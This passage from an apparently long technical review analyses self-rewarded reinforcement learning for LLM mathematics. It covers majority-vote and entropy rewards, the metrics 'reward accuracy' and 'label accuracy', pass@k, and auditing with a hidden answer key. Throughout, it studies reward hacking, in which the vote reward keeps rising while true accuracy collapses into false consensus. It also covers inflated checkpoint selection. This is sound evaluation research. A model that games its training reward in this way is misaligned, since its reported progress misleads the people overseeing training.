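The ratio of 31 to 1 also depends on uneven thresholds. A problem counts as degraded if it starts at 0.5 or higher and loses more than 0.2, but it counts as learned only if it starts below 0.15 and reaches 0.5, a gain of more than 0.35. A problem that rises from 0.20 to 0.95 is therefore classed as "marginal stable", which Lin and colleagues describe as having no significant change, even though the reverse fall would count as degradation.

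The categories also overlap and leave gaps. A problem that falls from 0.95 to 0.70 meets the conditions for both "stable always right" and "degraded", while one that falls from 0.75 to 0.58 fits no category.

The uneven thresholds hardly matter for Llama on MATH-500, because only 0.4% of problems are marginal stable. They matter more for Qwen3-4B, whose pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1% even though only 0.4% of problems count as learned. Its stably right problems make up 74.4% of the benchmark and start at an accuracy of 0.7 or higher, so they alone contribute at least 52.1 points to the initial average. If that average were 52.9%, the remaining quarter of the benchmark would have contributed almost nothing. More likely, accuracy had already risen by the first three checkpoints. In that case, the classification counts the model's early gains as initial ability.

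The weaker claim, that training mostly sharpens existing preferences, has better support. In the 25 single-problem runs by He and colleagues, only three greedy answers changed between right and wrong, even though each run lasted 100 epochs.

In those runs, two corrections and one loss raised greedy accuracy over the 25 problems by four points, and the average hid the loss. Sampled accuracy can rise much further even if no greedy answer flips. If the greedy answer is correct and its share of the responses grows from 0.6 to 1, pass@1 on that problem rises by 40 points.

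That ratio is very different from Lin and colleagues', but three flips are too few to establish a ratio. Each run also used only one problem, so damage couldn't spread from one problem to another.

Someone who asks the model a question once is better off if it gives the right answer 95% of the time instead of 60%, so calling sharpening an illusion seems too strong. But comparing the model's pass@k before and after training would be a better way than average accuracy to tell whether it can now solve problems it couldn't solve before.

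### Averages over several benchmarks

A rising average rules out a net loss only under the weights used in that average. Papers usually weight benchmarks equally, so one AIME problem can count as much as dozens of problems from a larger benchmark.

Wang and colleagues' TTRL results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct show how much this can matter. They adapted the model separately to six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Problems | Before (%) | After (%) |
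|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| AMC | 83 | 34.3 | 44.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 63.5 | 70.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 29.6 | 28.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 1,351 | 53.6 | 46.0 |

Average accuracy rises from 31.7% to 35.1% when each benchmark has equal weight, but falls from 51.6% to 49.1% when each problem does. Neither weighting is wrong, but the per-problem average falls because the large drop on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, outweighs the gains on other benchmarks.

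Each score in the table comes from a model trained on that benchmark's own questions, so the table doesn't measure how training on one task affects performance on another. No average over the training problems can measure that, however the problems are weighted.

### A decline that hasn't happened yet

An accurate score can also be a poor guide to how a model will do with further training. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with a majority-vote reward, its accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC at first matched or beat that of a model trained with an answer key. Accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. A researcher who stopped training at the peak would have seen good results and had no reason to expect the fall.

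He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts across five kinds of self-generated reward. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training set size made more difference. Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more showed reward hacking. This fits Shafayat et al.'s conjecture that a small set runs out of disagreements before much harm is done.

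The eventual fall can be severe. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, cites a majority-vote run in which rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

Reporting only the best checkpoint would hide such a fall, and picking it requires correct answers that a real user of these methods wouldn't have. Wang and colleagues therefore fixed the amount of training in advance and reported the final checkpoint. Across five models and six benchmarks, 3 of their 30 TTRL runs collapsed before the end. So did 11 of 30 runs with RENT, a method that rewards low token entropy.

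## How does a hidden answer key expose a false consensus?

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on two sets of 32 problems from the DAPO collection. They drew the first set at random. For the second, they sampled 64 responses to each candidate problem in advance and looked for problems on which a wrong answer won with more than 40% of the responses. In both runs, the majority-vote reward rose toward its maximum. In the first run, the share of correct responses also stayed high. In the second, the vote matched the correct answer on only one or two problems in a few early steps, and after about 100 steps it never did.

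Someone watching only the reward would have thought these two runs were equally successful. He and colleagues could tell them apart because they had a hidden answer key, a set of correct answers used only to measure the effects of training, not to calculate the reward.

### Four curves to log

Four quantities are worth recording at each training step:

| Curve | What it measures | Needs the key? |
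|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reward | Average reward that the vote gives the rollouts | No |
| True reward | Average reward that the key would give the same rollouts | Yes |
| Label accuracy | Share of problems whose pseudo-label is correct | Yes |
| Reward accuracy | Share of rollouts that get the same reward from the vote as from the key | Yes |

The average majority-vote reward equals the majority share, which is the fraction of rollouts that gave the most frequent answer. The true reward is the model's pass@1 on its training problems.

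Reward accuracy is the least intuitive of the four. For M problems with N rollouts each, He and colleagues define it as

$$\text{reward accuracy} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[r^{\text{vote}}_{ij} = r^{\text{key}}_{ij}\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two rewards for a rollout are equal and 0 if they differ. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 7, and eight rollouts end in 5, 5, 5, 7, 7, 1, 2 and 3. The vote picks 5, so the rewards are as follows:

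| Rollouts ending in | Reward from the vote | Reward from the key | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 7, 7 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The pseudo-label is wrong, so label accuracy on this problem is 0, but reward accuracy is 3/8. The majority-vote reward is also 3/8, and the true reward is 2/8. If training continues until all eight rollouts end in 5, the majority-vote reward rises to 1, while label accuracy, reward accuracy and the true reward are all 0.

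The appendix by He and colleagues illustrates the formula with the wrong case. It says that a correct minority response to a wrongly labelled problem gets the "appropriate (zero) pseudo-reward", but that response would earn a 1 under the answer key. On that reading, the two 7s would count as properly rewarded and reward accuracy would be 5/8. The formula is right, so the slip probably didn't affect the curves. Under a wrong label, only rollouts with a different wrong answer are properly rewarded, which is how Zuo and colleagues describe their "Lucky Hit".

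### What the gaps between the curves mean

For a given problem, let s be the share of rollouts that gave the majority answer, which serves as the pseudo-label, and let c be the share that gave the correct answer. If the pseudo-label is correct, then s = c and every reward is accurate. If it is wrong, the rewards are wrong for rollouts that gave either the majority answer or the correct one, so reward accuracy is 1 − s − c.

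The first concerns the two rewards. The majority-vote reward minus the true reward is the average of s − c, and only wrongly labelled problems contribute to it. This gap can't be negative, because no answer is more frequent than the winner. The majority-vote reward is therefore an upper limit on training accuracy, provided both come from the same rollouts. He et al. read a divergence between the two as a sign of reward hacking, but the warning sign is growth in the gap, because some gap usually exists before training starts. In the example above, the two rewards are already 3/8 and 2/8 at that point.

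Reward accuracy can also never be lower than label accuracy. The difference is the share of all rollouts that give a losing wrong answer to a wrongly labelled problem. Zuo and colleagues report a reward accuracy of 92% and a label accuracy of 37% on AIME 2024, so 55% of the rollouts gave such answers and only 8% received the wrong reward. Later in that run, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50% while reward accuracy stayed above 75%. For most of training, then, at least a quarter of the rollouts were still wrong answers that lost the vote, and the model was far from consensus collapse.

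As the scattered answers disappear, reward accuracy falls toward label accuracy. If training only made the model give each problem's initial most common answer more often, label accuracy would stay the same and reward accuracy would fall no further than that level. If reward accuracy falls below the initial label accuracy, some votes that used to be right are now wrong.

| What the curves do | Likely explanation |
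|---|---|
| Both rewards rise together and label accuracy holds | Rollouts are converging on correct answers |
| The gap between the rewards grows, label accuracy holds, reward accuracy falls toward it | Correct and wrong majorities are both hardening |
| Label accuracy falls | Correct majorities are turning into wrong ones |
| Majority-vote reward falls and reward accuracy rises | Answers are scattering, so the true reward needs checking |

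The last row is there because reward accuracy can be high even when the model is useless. If eight rollouts give eight different wrong answers, the true reward is 0 but the reward accuracy is 7/8.

Confidence rewards aren't limited to 0 and 1, so He and colleagues adapt these definitions. They count a label as correct if the highest-scoring rollout for the problem is correct, and they replace reward accuracy with the correlation between a rollout's score and its correctness.

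### A twin trained on the true labels

Held-out accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the votes, such as a learning rate that is too high. In He and colleagues' long run on the DAPO problems, a comparison model trained with the true labels helps rule out such causes. Both runs started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and used GRPO with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem.

It is less odd than it sounds that the vote-trained model at first matched or beat its twin. When none of the eight rollouts is correct, the model learns nothing from the key, whereas a vote still produces a winner. If training at first mostly improves general habits, such as finishing within the length limit, those extra updates may help even when the winner is wrong. (He and colleagues don't test this explanation.)

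When the vote-trained model's benchmark accuracy later declined, its reward accuracy on the training problems fell too. The twin had the same problems and the same update rule, so neither the problems nor the rule alone can explain the difference between the two models. The fall in reward accuracy also points to the labels as the cause, which a drop in benchmark scores alone couldn't do.

Some of the other settings that He and colleagues tried led to a much earlier decline. Splitting each batch into single-problem updates led to collapse within 20 steps, and raising the number of rollouts to 16 or 32 did so within about 220 and 180 steps, respectively. The most stable combination still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. The researchers had chosen it with access to benchmark answers, which a user without a key wouldn't have.

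A shorter comparison can miss all this. Zuo and colleagues compared TTRL with training on the true labels, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 500 problems of MATH-500, and the two accuracy curves stayed close together. Their run made ten passes through this small set. This is good evidence that training on votes can work nearly as well as training on an answer key for that long on those problems, but He and colleagues' results looked the same in the early phase.

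Reward accuracy also shows how complete a collapse is. He et al. say that a model has collapsed when its reward accuracy drops below 1%. Label accuracy can't be higher than reward accuracy, so the majority vote must then be wrong on more than 99% of problems. If the model's first votes were right more than 1% of the time, sharpening alone couldn't cause this, so the model must have lost correct majorities during training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by about step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was near zero by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is similar in size to Qwen2.5-1.5B but had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, stayed above 80% throughout.

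He and colleagues propose using the training step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The test as defined needs a key for at least a sample of the training problems, because it relies on reward accuracy, which can't be computed without correct answers, although He and colleagues describe it as needing none.

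### Agreement without accuracy on AIME 2025

In Wang and colleagues' AIME 2025 run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's answers came to agree with one another almost completely as its accuracy fell to zero, which is a nearly pure case of false consensus.

The untrained model's score of 0.8% is only eight correct responses out of 960, and it could easily lose all eight by chance. The stronger evidence of false consensus is a majority share near 1 with a label accuracy near zero, which can occur together only if the model has settled on wrong answers to nearly every problem. All four adaptation methods that Wang and colleagues compared collapsed for this model and benchmark. They also collapsed for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where it started at 0.3%.

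Milder cases can be seen in the published scores. With 30 problems and 32 responses to each, a score can be any multiple of 1/960. But if a model answers each problem either always correctly or never correctly, its score must be a multiple of 1/30, such as 3.3%, 6.7% or 10.0%. None of the ten scores that Wang and colleagues report for untrained models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 is a multiple of 1/30. Of the 29 scores for adapted models whose runs didn't collapse, 20 are, compared with about one expected by chance.

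After adaptation, most of these models seem to have solved each problem either almost every time or almost never. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 3.3% on AIME 2025 after TTRL, it probably got one problem right every time and never produced the correct answer to the other 29. We can't tell from the score whether the wrong responses to each of those 29 problems agreed with each other. Checking that requires the majority share on each problem, which is a reason to publish the four curves for each problem and not only as averages.

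### Where wrong majorities are common

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a wrong answer wins the vote on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, and found that the share rose sharply with difficulty. Figures from other work fit this pattern, though they come from different models. Li and Long found that the majority answer was wrong on 27% to 28% of MATH-500 problems. Zuo and colleagues reported a label accuracy of 37% on AIME 2024, which implies that the majority was wrong on 63% of problems. In Wang and colleagues' AIME 2025 run, nearly every majority answer was wrong.

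Accuracy also varies with difficulty within a single benchmark. Liao and colleagues found that after TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 73% overall on MATH-500, but its accuracy was 95.0% on the easiest of the five official levels, 69.7% on the fourth and 47.0% on the hardest.

Running code to check responses doesn't seem to replace an answer key on the problems where wrong majorities are most common. Liao and colleagues gave extra votes to rollouts whose answer matched the output of a short program. This changed the winning answer on 12.9% of MATH-500 problems, 10.8% of AMC problems and 5.4% of AIME 2024 problems. The winning answer therefore changed least often on the problems that most needed corrections, and not every change is a correction.

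### Which problems to label

Few people who want to train without an answer key could label every problem, but many could label a small sample. The safest choice is a random sample of the training problems, drawn before training begins. The model should still train on these problems with its own votes, as it does on the rest. Otherwise, label accuracy on the sample would no longer show how training affects the other problems.

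Two shortcuts in choosing which problems to label can bias the audit. People who label whatever is quickest to solve will mostly pick easy problems, where wrong majorities are rarest. Labelling only the problems on which the rollouts disagree saves effort, but it leaves out the unanimous wrong answers that the audit is meant to find.

A separate benchmark cannot replace this sample. In He and colleagues' run on 32 problems whose majority answers were mostly wrong, accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC improved even as label accuracy on the training problems fell to zero. Anyone checking only the benchmarks would have seen a gain and missed the false consensus, while results on the training problems alone would have suggested that the model learned nothing of value.

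DAPO has 17,398 problems, so labelling one in a hundred gives a sample of 174. At 64 problems per training step, an average step includes fewer than one of them, and a curve plotted step by step would be mostly noise. It works better to pause training at regular intervals and sample fresh rollouts for all 174. Eight rollouts each makes 1,392 responses, about as many as in 2.7 training steps. An audit every 50 steps would add roughly 5% to the number of responses generated.

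The results should then be broken down by initial majority share and by difficulty. In the following invented audit, label accuracy is 47% at both checks:

| Initial majority share | Problems | Correct labels at the start | Correct labels later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one third | 70 | 14 | 22 |
| One third to two thirds | 60 | 30 | 31 |
| Over two thirds | 44 | 38 | 29 |
| All | 174 | 82 | 82 |

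The model has lost at least nine majorities in the group where sharpening should make correct answers safest, even though the bottom row suggests no change. These losses suggest that updates on other problems are doing damage. The same group began with six wrong labels, which were false consensuses before any training and which voting is unlikely to correct.

Problems should stay in the group they started in. If the auditor regroups them at each check, every problem whose wrong majority grows enough moves into the top group and lowers that group's label accuracy, even if no label has changed. The initial majority share should also come from more than eight rollouts where possible, since a share based on only eight can easily put a problem in the wrong group.

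Official difficulty levels are a better measure than the trained model's own success rate, which changes during training. If an important group is rare, the auditor can label extra problems from it and then weight each group by its true size when computing the overall average.

### How far a small sample can be trusted

For a random sample of n problems with accuracy p, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

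With 174 problems and a label accuracy of 30%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 23% to 37%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many labels. With 30 problems, the size of an AIME set, the standard error is 8.4 points and the interval runs from about 14% to 46%.

Repeating the test on the same problems gives a narrower spread, but it doesn't show how much the score would change with different problems. Liao and colleagues report standard deviations across runs of 2.1 and 3.8 points for two TTRL-trained models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. These figures cover some of the randomness in the process, but not the variation from using another 30 problems. That variation matters a lot for a claim about competition mathematics in general, though little to someone who only wants the model to do well on those 30 questions.

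Extra responses per problem reduce only the part of the error that comes from the model's own inconsistency. After consensus collapse, that inconsistency is gone, so 32 identical responses to a problem carry no more information than one. The same applies to reward accuracy. Once the rollouts for each problem agree, the 1,392 rollouts in the audit above have an effective sample size of 174, one per problem. At 30% accuracy, the standard error is then 3.5 points, compared with 1.2 points if all the rollouts were independent.

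Changes over time are easier to detect than levels if the auditor uses the same problems at each check. Suppose correct labels fall from 52 of 174 to 42, a drop of 5.7 points. If the second check used a new random sample, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 points, and the drop could well be chance. When the problems stay the same, only those whose labels switched between right and wrong matter. If 14 labels went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, the standard error is 2.4 points. A split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time if switches in either direction were equally likely.

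Even an audit that finds no errors doesn't rule out wrong labels. If 5% of all labels were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So finding no errors in 60 labels is still consistent with an error rate of nearly 5%, which in DAPO would be around 850 problems. In general, if a random sample of n labels contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free labels.

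### Using the key to choose a checkpoint

An answer key stays hidden only as long as nobody uses it to choose a model. If researchers save 20 checkpoints, score each one against the correct answers and report the best, the result is partly supervised, even though the reward never used those answers. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints conveys little information, at most 4.3 bits, but in a run where accuracy rises and then collapses, it can determine whether the reported model is good or ruined.

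Choosing a checkpoint this way also inflates its score. Suppose all 20 checkpoints were equally good and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the smaller of Liao and colleagues' two figures. The highest-scoring one would on average appear about 4 points better than it is. Choosing the checkpoint on half of the labelled problems and reporting its accuracy on the other half removes this inflation, but the choice still relies on correct answers.

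Wang and colleagues' rule of fixing the amount of training in advance and reporting the final checkpoint avoids both problems, but only if the researchers didn't choose that amount based on earlier runs on the same benchmark.

Using a small answer key to decide when to stop training may still be sensible. But a run that used 174 correct answers to pick its checkpoint should be compared with one that used the same 174 answers as training labels.

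## What do entropy and diversity measures reveal, and when do they mislead?

Self-rewarded training tends to make a model's outputs more alike, so researchers often track how much those outputs still vary. They use four main measures, which papers tend to group under headings such as "diversity" or "exploration". One measure can rise while another falls, and only pass@k depends on whether any answer is correct.

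### Four quantities on one problem

For a rollout of T tokens, token entropy is

$$\text{token entropy} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log_2 p_t(v)$$

where p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t. A position with two equally likely tokens contributes 1 bit, and a position where the model is certain contributes nothing.

Answer entropy applies the same idea to final answers. If q(a) is the share of rollouts that end in answer a, then

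$$\text{answer entropy} = -\sum_{a} q(a)\log_2 q(a)$$

The number of distinct answers simply counts how many different answers occur. Pass@k also requires the correct answer. If c of N rollouts are correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of k rollouts that include at least one correct one.

In the coat problem from the first section, the correct answer is 100 and the tempting mistake is 96. Two groups of eight rollouts give these values:

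| Final answers | Answer entropy | Distinct answers | Pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 100, two 96, one 64 | 1.30 bits | 3 | 0.89 |
| Five 96, two 100, one 64 | 1.30 bits | 3 | 0.46 |

Answer entropy and the number of distinct answers are the same in both rows, because neither calculation uses the correct answer.

Token entropy isn't in the table because final answers don't determine it. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens, and all but one have probability 1. At the remaining token, the model divides by 0.8 with probability 0.75 or multiplies by 1.2 with probability 0.25. That token decides the answer and has 0.81 bits of entropy, but it adds only 0.0027 bits to the average over 300 tokens. An even choice between "so" and "therefore" would add slightly more without affecting the answer. Answers can also vary widely when average token entropy is low. An average of 0.01 bits over 500 tokens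 totals 5 bits, enough for 32 equally likely answers.

### Varied text with one answer, and uniform text that is right

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, print a response from a vote-trained model to a problem about the vertical asymptotes of a fraction. The model correctly finds them at −2/3 and −1, adds them to get −5/3, and then gives 1 as its final answer. If eight rollouts did this in eight different wordings, token entropy could look healthy, but answer entropy would be 0, there would be one distinct answer, and pass@8 would be 0. (The nearly random text in Shafayat and colleagues' long run is a more extreme case.)

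Ye and colleagues also measured how far training had moved the model from its starting point, separately for answer tokens and reasoning tokens. Under voting, the divergence rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. Because the answer is a tiny part of the response, an average over all tokens can hide a change in the answer tokens.

In the opposite case, all eight rollouts divide 80 by 0.8 in nearly the same words and get 100. Token entropy is close to zero, answer entropy is zero and there is one distinct answer, but pass@1 and pass@8 are both 1. The loss of diversity doesn't matter to someone who only wants the price of the coat.

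Correct solutions can be quite uniform even before training. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a larger model compare pairs of correct solutions that the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base had written for the same AIME 2024 problems. The larger model judged the mathematical approaches to be different in only 11.1% of pairs, but this figure is rough because the comparison started with just 25 pairs.

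### When every problem gets the same answer

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems with eight rollouts per problem. Under a majority-vote reward, the average number of distinct answers per problem fell steadily toward one. It stayed well above one when they trained the same model with an answer key.

A fall toward one distinct answer per problem is ambiguous, because it would also happen if the model had learned to solve every problem. Counting distinct answers across problems is more informative. In Ye and colleagues' voting runs, the model eventually gave the same final answer to every problem in a batch of 128, and then the same answer from one batch to the next. Different problems mostly have different answers, so the model can't have been converging on correct ones.

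With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, that answer was 1. Nearly every response over the last 50 steps ended in 1. This is the run described earlier in which accuracy ended at 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

The sharpening formula treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain this. Ye and colleagues propose a mechanism based on shared parameters. In their simplified model, each answer has a bias term that is the same for every problem. When an answer wins a vote, the update raises its bias, which makes it more likely on all other problems and helps it win those votes too. The derivation treats whole answers as single choices and holds everything else fixed, so it shows how one answer could spread but not how fast.

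### How much pass@k falls under voting

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with TTRL on three sets of problems, and tested each resulting model on five benchmarks. Of the 30 comparisons with the untrained models, pass@1 rose in 28 and pass@16 fell in 24. The losses were largest after training on the 30 AIME 2024 problems:

| Model | Tested on | Pass@1, before and after (%) | Pass@16, before and after (%) |
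|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 10.0 → 16.7 | 32.4 → 16.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2025 | 5.5 → 4.6 | 30.0 → 18.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AMC | 39.3 → 43.6 | 75.2 → 65.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | 12.0 → 20.0 | 39.4 → 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2025 | 8.2 → 11.4 | 30.8 → 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AMC | 38.7 → 49.5 | 77.6 → 69.1 |

On AIME 2024 itself, pass@1 and pass@16 are equal after training, so the smaller model solved the same five problems on every attempt, the larger one solved the same six, and neither ever solved any other problem.

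Pass@16 also fell on AIME 2025 and AMC, which weren't in the training set. Earlier sections described voting on small sets as relatively stable, based mostly on average accuracy. These results suggest that average accuracy can stay stable during a small-set run even as the model becomes less likely to find a correct answer to a new problem in 16 attempts.

Pass@16 doesn't always fall. When the 8B model trained on MATH-500 instead, pass@16 rose slightly or moderately on four of the five benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on AIME 2024, and its pass@16 on that benchmark rose from 80.8% to 86.2%. That run lasted only 30 steps, so it's unclear whether the model's size prevented a loss or the run was too short for one to appear.

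Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained three models on the benchmark questions themselves. Average accuracy rose in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while pass@k (with k between 4 and 16) fell in 10. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AMC, average accuracy rose from 17.5% to 21.1% while pass@8 fell from 49.4% to 31.3%. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, pass@4 rose for all three models.

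They mix up accuracy and pass@k when they discuss the Llama result. They take a fall in average accuracy from 36.92% to 35.09% as a sign of convergence on wrong answers, but those numbers average five accuracy scores together with five pass@k scores. Mean accuracy alone rose from 27.6% to 33.2%, so the model got better at answering in one attempt. Mean pass@k fell from 46.3% to 37.0%, which means the model became less likely to find a correct answer in several attempts.

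### A diversity measure that can fall for a good reason

Zhou and colleagues also measured correct-minority availability, which is the share of problems with a wrong majority answer that had at least one correct rollout. For Qwen3-4B-Base trained on MATH-500, it fell from 46.6% to 34.4% over 180 steps. They interpret this as the loss of answers that could have overturned a wrong majority.

But availability also falls when a correct minority becomes the majority, because that problem no longer counts as a wrong majority. The pass@16 figures reported alongside it allow a rough check, assuming that both measures used the same number of rollouts. Pass@16 barely changed, from 88.3% to 88.0%, so the number of problems with no correct rollout went from about 58 to 60 out of 500. Those problems made up 53.4% of the wrong majorities at the start and 65.6% at the end, so the total number of wrong majorities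 must have dropped from about 110 to 91. Most of the fall in availability would then come from problems whose majority answer became correct.

This check depends heavily on the final pass@16. Zhou and colleagues report 83.2% in their main results for the same model and training set, presumably from a different checkpoint or evaluation. If the check used that figure, it would show that the number of wrong majorities rose. Tracking a fixed group of problems from the start would make the case for lost alternatives clearer.

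### Diversity loss with correct labels

Training with an answer key can reduce diversity too. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set with correct labels. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 64.5% to 77.5% and pass@4 rose by 0.8 points, but pass@8 fell by 1.6 points and pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. Whether the trained model looks better or worse than the original therefore depends on which k a paper reports.

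The loss also grows with training time. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average pass@256 on two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while average pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%.

A fall in pass@k after voting therefore doesn't show that voting caused it. The useful comparison is again with a twin trained on the true labels. Both models need the same sampling temperature in testing, since a higher temperature makes outputs more varied. Ye and colleagues provide such a comparison for models trained on the 7,500 MATH problems. These are averages of pass@k over five mathematics benchmarks:

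| Model | Before (%) | After training with a key (%) | After voting (%) | Voting minus key (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.6 | 55.4 | 52.5 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.8 | 62.5 | 61.5 | −1.0 |

For the two Qwen models, pass@k rose after training by voting, and the shortfall appears only when each is compared with its twin trained with an answer key. For Llama, pass@k fell by 4.1 points after voting and by 0.8 after training with a key. On AMC alone, Llama solved 41 of 83 problems at least once in eight attempts before training, 36 after training with a key and 33 after voting. Most of that loss would have happened even with correct labels, and the three-problem difference between the two training methods could easily be chance.

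These gaps are much smaller than the 45 points that Shen and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AMC23. They trained on the test problems, which gives voting more opportunity to lock in answers to those problems. Ye and colleagues also report the best checkpoint for any baseline that collapsed late in training, so their table leaves out the worst damage.

### Entropy needs a twin too

When He and colleagues compared voting with true labels on the DAPO problems, token entropy fell faster under voting. This difference in speed is more informative than the fall itself. But even a large drop in entropy is a poor predictor of how much pass@k will change. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH with a reward for low token entropy, and its pass@16 on AIME 2024 fell only from 32.4% to 31.3%. Voting on the same data, which doesn't reward low token entropy directly, lowered it to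 23.2%.

Training can also fail without any fall in entropy, so an alarm that triggers only when entropy drops can miss failures. Ye and colleagues ran several methods for ten passes through the data. With self-certainty, entropy vanished as the model began repeating itself confidently. With CoReward, which votes across paraphrased versions of each question, entropy drifted upward as the model degraded. A separate study by He and colleagues used self-certainty with a high sampling temperature. Entropy stayed high throughout, but benchmark scores were lower than at a moderate temperature.

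### Can a model gain abilities while pass@k falls?

Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256 after reinforcement learning doesn't imply that training added no new ability. Some researchers treat pass@256 as a measure of what a model can solve at all, because it allows 256 attempts at each problem, and on that view a fall suggests that the model learned nothing new.

Their argument starts from how pass@k depends on p, the probability that a single rollout is correct. Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a small increase in p raises it at the rate

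$$\frac{d\,\text{pass@}k}{dp} = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For large k, this rate is very large when p is near zero but quickly becomes negligible as p grows. If one of eight training rollouts is correct, the natural estimate of p is 1/8, which puts pass@256 within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further updates on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256. They also sharpen the model, which can make rare correct answers to other problems too unlikely to appear in 256 samples. Most updates in ordinary training are on problems with at least one correct rollout, so pass@256 can fall overall even as the model starts solving some problems it couldn't solve before.

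One success in eight rollouts can be luck, which weakens the argument somewhat. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.005 per rollout, about 4% of groups of eight will contain at least one correct answer. Pass@256 for that problem is only 0.72, so an update on it could still help. The main point still holds because pass@k is an average over problems, so losses on some problems can hide gains on others. Pass@1 can hide losses in the same way.

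To check for real gains, Chen and colleagues gave the original and trained models 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from three benchmarks outside the training set. The original model never solved 265 of these problems. After 20 passes through the training data, the trained model solved 38 of those 265 at least once, but it never solved 152 of the 711 problems that the original had solved.

Many of these changes could be noise. If p stays the same and a problem has one correct response across both tests, that response is equally likely to appear in either. With five correct responses, the chance that all of them fall in the second test is about 3%. Only 3 of the 38 apparent gains had at least five correct responses, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. Gains and losses should have been about equally common if training had changed nothing, so the net loss is real, but only a few problems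 provide good evidence of a gain. Even those may not be new abilities in the strict sense, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Chen and colleagues provide better support with an experiment in which they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong. Pass@256 on the harder benchmarks rose above the original model's, though they ran each method only once. The update penalizes all eight wrong attempts, which leaves more probability for answers the model hasn't tried. Majority voting can't do the same, because it would reward the most common mistake.

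### Higher starting entropy went with faster collapse

In two pairs of models, He et al. found that the model with more initial diversity lasted less time under voting. If diversity protected models from false consensus, it should have lasted longer. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a model trained further on worked solutions or instructions. The pairs were Qwen2.5-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT.

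Both base models began with higher token entropy but collapsed early. The Tulu model improved for a while before it collapsed, and the distilled Qwen model never collapsed. He et al. conclude that entropy is a consequence of sharpening and doesn't determine whether sharpening helps or hurts.

Two pairs of base and fine-tuned models can't isolate the effect of entropy, because the fine-tuned models had also learned more about solving problems. High entropy in a base model may mostly reflect many different mistakes, in which case fewer of its votes go to the correct answer. Fine-tuning also doesn't always help. In a wider comparison by He and colleagues, the majority-vote reward of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached its maximum by about step 180, as it did for the base model, while the rewards of the distilled and mathematics-specialized models stayed between 0.3 and 0.6. Starting entropy is therefore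 a poor way to choose a model for this kind of training.

### Pass@k and lucky guesses

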